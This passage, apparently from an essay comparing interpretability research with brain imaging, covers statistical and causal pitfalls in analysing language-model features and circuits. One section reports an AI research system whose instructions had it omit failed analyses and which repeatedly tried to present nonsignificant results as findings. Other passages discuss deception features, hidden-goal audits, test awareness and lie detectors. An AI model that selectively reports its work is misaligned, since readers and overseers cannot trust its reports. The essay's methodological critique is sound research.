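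Suppose deception is present at 1,000 of a million tokens, and the feature is active at 800 of those and at 9,200 others. The feature is then active at 80 percent of the deceptive tokens and fewer than 1 percent of the rest, which gives a Bayes factor of about 87, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area and language. Yet because deception is rare, only 8 percent of the tokens where the feature is active are deceptive. Reading the top twenty passages won't show this if the feature is most active at deceptive tokens. A feature named from its top passages may also respond to text about lying, whether or not the model is lying.

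*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a more concrete case. Its naming rule gave 118 of the 600 features the same name, "send", which is the second half of "Townsend". This token occurred 140 times in the text used for naming, always in the same article, and never in the text used for testing. The test therefore could not show whether the features responded to the name "Townsend", the article's subject or its style.

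Researchers can reduce such errors by checking a feature at all levels of activity and on text from other sources, and by measuring what happens when they remove it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that, on new text, removing features chosen for their correlation with a behaviour had smaller effects than removing features chosen for their estimated influence on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) argues that the field already has the techniques it needs, but lacks the discipline to apply them in sequence and report negative or partial results. That is an impression from observed cases, and we don't know how often researchers rely on a feature's name without testing it.

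### Scanning many components

Removing components one at a time brings back the multiple comparisons problem. A researcher who tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and reports only the largest effect will probably exaggerate it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence intervals that allow for this search. If each test run gives a score from 0 to 1, the simplest interval for the average of $n$ runs extends on either side by

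$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. To scan $K$ components, the researcher replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$, which is a Bonferroni correction. With 2,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.030 for one component and 0.047 for each of 144.

There is then at least a 95 percent probability that all 144 intervals contain their true values, including the interval for whichever head looks best. Unlike a corrected p-value, these intervals also limit how much selection can exaggerate the effect. The estimate at the centre of the best head's interval will still be too high on average, so readers should pay attention to the lower end.

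Researchers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks good enough. Asiaee allows for this by dividing $\delta$ among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin for one component from 0.030 to 0.070. A second method narrows the margin when the scores vary little. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible true value, and rules out any value against which that money grows twentyfold. For circuits in GPT-2 small's name task, this reduced the margin to about 0.005.

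Asiaee warns that a precise interval doesn't show that the researcher has measured the right thing. In one experiment, a simplified version of an image-recognition network matched the original 99 percent of the time when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when the chance was one in two. The method also can't be used to choose between circuits that all do well. In the name task, circuits of 3 and 13 heads both recovered more than 95 percent of the normal behaviour.

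### An AI scientist that omits its failures

A study can correct for every test it runs and still report only some of them. In *OmniScientist*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) present an AI system that chooses a research question, runs the analyses and writes the paper. They tried it on 36 datasets from fields such as seismology and pathology. None of the studies concerned interpretability, but the system's instructions combine a strict correction for multiple tests with selective reporting.

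The instructions tell the system to count every statistical test it ran and correct for all of them. They also tell it to choose its strongest supported analysis as the headline result after the work is finished. If an analysis failed or was weak, even the main test it had planned, the instructions state that "the paper does not mention it". Across the 36 runs, the system included 265 analyses in its papers and left out 67, about a fifth of the total. In 26 runs, it first tried to present a nonsignificant analysis as a finding, and an automatic check made it remove the analysis.

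The correction covers the omitted tests, so leaving them out doesn't make the remaining p-values artificially low. The system can also report that a hypothesis failed or only partly held, as it did in 19 runs. But readers can't tell whether an omitted analysis contradicted the main result, and the reported effects will tend to be exaggerated, as they were in small fMRI studies that reported only what passed the threshold. The system already logs the failed analyses, so it could easily list them at the end of each paper.

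## Where does the comparison between brain imaging and interpretability fail?

Many errors in brain imaging began with the measurements. A voxel pools the activity of a large population of nerve cells, the BOLD signal lags behind that activity by seconds, and two scans of the same person can give different results. Interpretability researchers avoid these problems because their measurements are exact, but they have other problems that exact measurements don't solve.

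### What researchers can do to a network

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by a researcher who studies neural networks, lists the advantages of interpretability over neuroscience. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. If they forget to record something, they can go back to the same neurons, which haven't changed. They also know the strength of every connection, which neuroscientists wouldn't know even with a complete wiring diagram of a brain.

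Changing a network is easy too. In a network that generates images, researchers switched off certain neurons, and trees or windows disappeared from the pictures. In a network that plays a game, researchers removed a feature, and the player stopped reacting to one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Brain researchers seldom get such a chance. Parvizi and colleagues could stimulate the face area of a patient's brain only because he already had electrodes implanted there for epilepsy.

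Laboratories can also share identical copies of a network, so a second team can test the same neuron that the first team described. The 70 teams that analysed the same brain scans would have had to bring back the 108 volunteers to run a new experiment.

Null models are also easy to build in interpretability, because researchers can create random networks whenever they like. Twenty are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, if the trained network beats them all. In brain imaging, the flaw in cluster inference went unnoticed for years partly because researchers had too few scans to test it on.

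Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They are easier to experiment on, but even an exact experiment can be consistent with several explanations.

### When everything is significant

Small samples made fMRI researchers miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they found. Interpretability researchers can have the opposite problem, because prompts cost almost nothing. Suppose a probe answers a yes-or-no question correctly 50.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With $n$ prompts, its z-score is

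$$z = \frac{0.505 - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{n}} = 0.01\sqrt{n}$$

The probe is equally useless with 10,000 prompts or a million, but $z$ rises from 1, which is not significant, to 10, which gives a p-value below $10^{-22}$.

Effect size and the choice of baseline matter more than the p-value. In the place-name test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on the raw embeddings beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. The final trained layers beat random ones by a quarter of that margin. Both comparisons would give a p-value near zero, but only the second tests what the layers had learned. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends strong baselines and effect sizes with 95 percent confidence intervals.

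### Many prompts, one model

Running a million prompts through one network provides evidence about that network only, just as scanning one volunteer more times provides little evidence about people in general.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what we can infer about other networks from such evidence. Networks with the same design and training text can still differ because each starts from different random weights, set by a number called a seed. Trott studied attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds per size.

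These heads developed at about the same stage of training in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, so a finding of "layer 3" from one seed might not hold for another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern in how models resolve ambiguous words. Performance developed in much the same way across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer with the key heads varied.

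A simple calculation shows how little one network can establish. If a share $s$ of all similar networks contain some mechanism, the chance of finding it in all of $k$ randomly chosen ones is $s^k$. At the usual 95 percent level, a researcher who finds it every time can rule out any share below

$$s = 0.05^{1/k}$$

This limit is 5 percent for one network, however many prompts the researcher used, and 72 percent for nine. The result still applies only to networks with the same design and training text but different seeds.

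Trott deliberately chose a very simple mechanism and measured which tokens the heads attend to, not how they affect the model's predictions. More complicated mechanisms may vary more between versions of a model, but researchers often can't check because most developers release only one.

Studying a single network is sometimes enough in interpretability. Brain researchers are rarely interested in one particular volunteer, but millions of people may use the same AI model. A safety team that wants to know whether that model recognises when it is being tested doesn't need to generalise to other models, just as a surgeon planning an operation needs a map of only one patient's brain. This reasoning applies less well to the many studies of small, old models such as GPT-2 small, since few people care about those models for their own sake.

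### Two paths from input to output

Even with unlimited prompts and every model of interest, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so telling them apart requires a magnet rather than more careful looking or weighing.

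*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a very small example. A network has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher keeps some parts, sets the rest to 0 and checks whether the output still equals $X$. Removing $B$ leaves "$A$ or 0" and removing $A$ leaves "0 or $B$", both of which equal $X$. The network breaks only if she removes both $A$ and $B$.

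Three circuits now have perfect scores: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. More data can't separate them, because there are only two possible inputs and all three get both right. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, which are exact copies of each other, and discards the only circuit that describes the whole network.

The researcher can settle the question by setting each part separately. Suppose the input is 0 and she forces one part to 1:

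| Change, with $X = 0$ | Real output | Predicted by $A$ alone | Predicted by $B$ alone | Predicted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only $B$ leaves out $A$, so it wrongly predicts that changing $A$ has no effect, and the circuit with only $A$ wrongly predicts the same about $B$. The circuit with both parts predicts correctly each time.

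If $Y$ were a harmful behaviour, an engineer who thought the $A$ circuit explained it might disable $A$ and find that the behaviour continued through $B$. In real language models, removing an apparently important part sometimes changes little because other parts compensate. The backups in a large model may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal them.

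Setting parts separately doesn't always produce a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR ("one or the other but not both"). With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

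They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. The same kind of test settled the two-path example, but here it produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

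These are toy networks, and a language model trained on vast amounts of text might allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger networks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Rival explanations can be harmless when they make the same predictions. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same things, and physicists use whichever is convenient. But the $A$ and $B$ circuits make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the network, so it matters which one an engineer believes.

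Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to limit each claim to what their experiment can support. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, that layer contains information about refusal. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the edit affects refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

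### What should researchers fix first?

Some researchers think better statistics should come first. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) observe that many interpretability findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgement, which invites cherry-picking. The field also has no agreed way to measure whether an interpretation is complete. They suggest statistical corrections for screening thousands of neurons, and a score for how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains.

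The case for this is strong because the checks need little extra computation. Researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate their uncertainty, and Mahale argues that measuring how much a circuit depends on the choice of analysis adds little to the computation needed to find the circuit. However, no correction would have helped with the two paths, since all three circuits had perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports statistical reform but accepts that better uncertainty estimates can't make an explanation identifiable. That requires different experiments or a narrower question.

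Others expect better methods to fix these faults. Brain imaging offers some support, since a change in FSL's default threshold may have done more to improve practice than years of advice. But many of the improvements to probes and autoencoders so far have been statistical, such as limiting a probe's complexity or adding a random baseline. Researchers also need a reliable test to know that a new method is better. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made them better at reconstructing activations, without knowing how much that improvement mattered.

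The team now judges its work mainly by usefulness. It chooses a practical task that stands in for a future safety problem and tries the simplest methods first. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. Researchers can find out from such tasks that they were wrong. The team expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. When Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to notice that it was being tested, a direction derived from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as autoencoder features.

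This approach also avoids some arguments about identifiability, because a tool can be useful even if several explanations of it are possible. But a usefulness test without a baseline can mislead too. Suppose that suppressing a "sabotage" feature lowers a model's rate of sabotage from 10 percent to 4 percent, but suppressing random features with equal strength lowers it to 5 percent, because any large disturbance makes the model less capable of sabotage. Little of the drop is then specific to the "sabotage" feature. Anthropic's experiment was more convincing because it included random features.

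A tool may also succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models which openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team recommends baselines for new methods and regular attempts to break its own tests, so it disagrees with the statistical reformers less than it first appears to.

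The case for an exemption is strongest for exploratory work. Potts values "wild exploratory experiments" alongside careful theory, and a researcher who had to justify every idea in advance would miss many good ones. Researchers supervised by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it, and only then asked testable questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to manipulate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

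The exemption should end when researchers present a hypothesis as a finding. Otherwise they repeat the after-the-fact reverse inferences that Poldrack criticized in brain imaging. Google DeepMind suggests limiting exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then testing the hypothesis with a prediction about the model's behaviour. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this feature seems meaningful". Researchers who tried many vectors before finding one that worked should also remeasure its effect on new scenarios.
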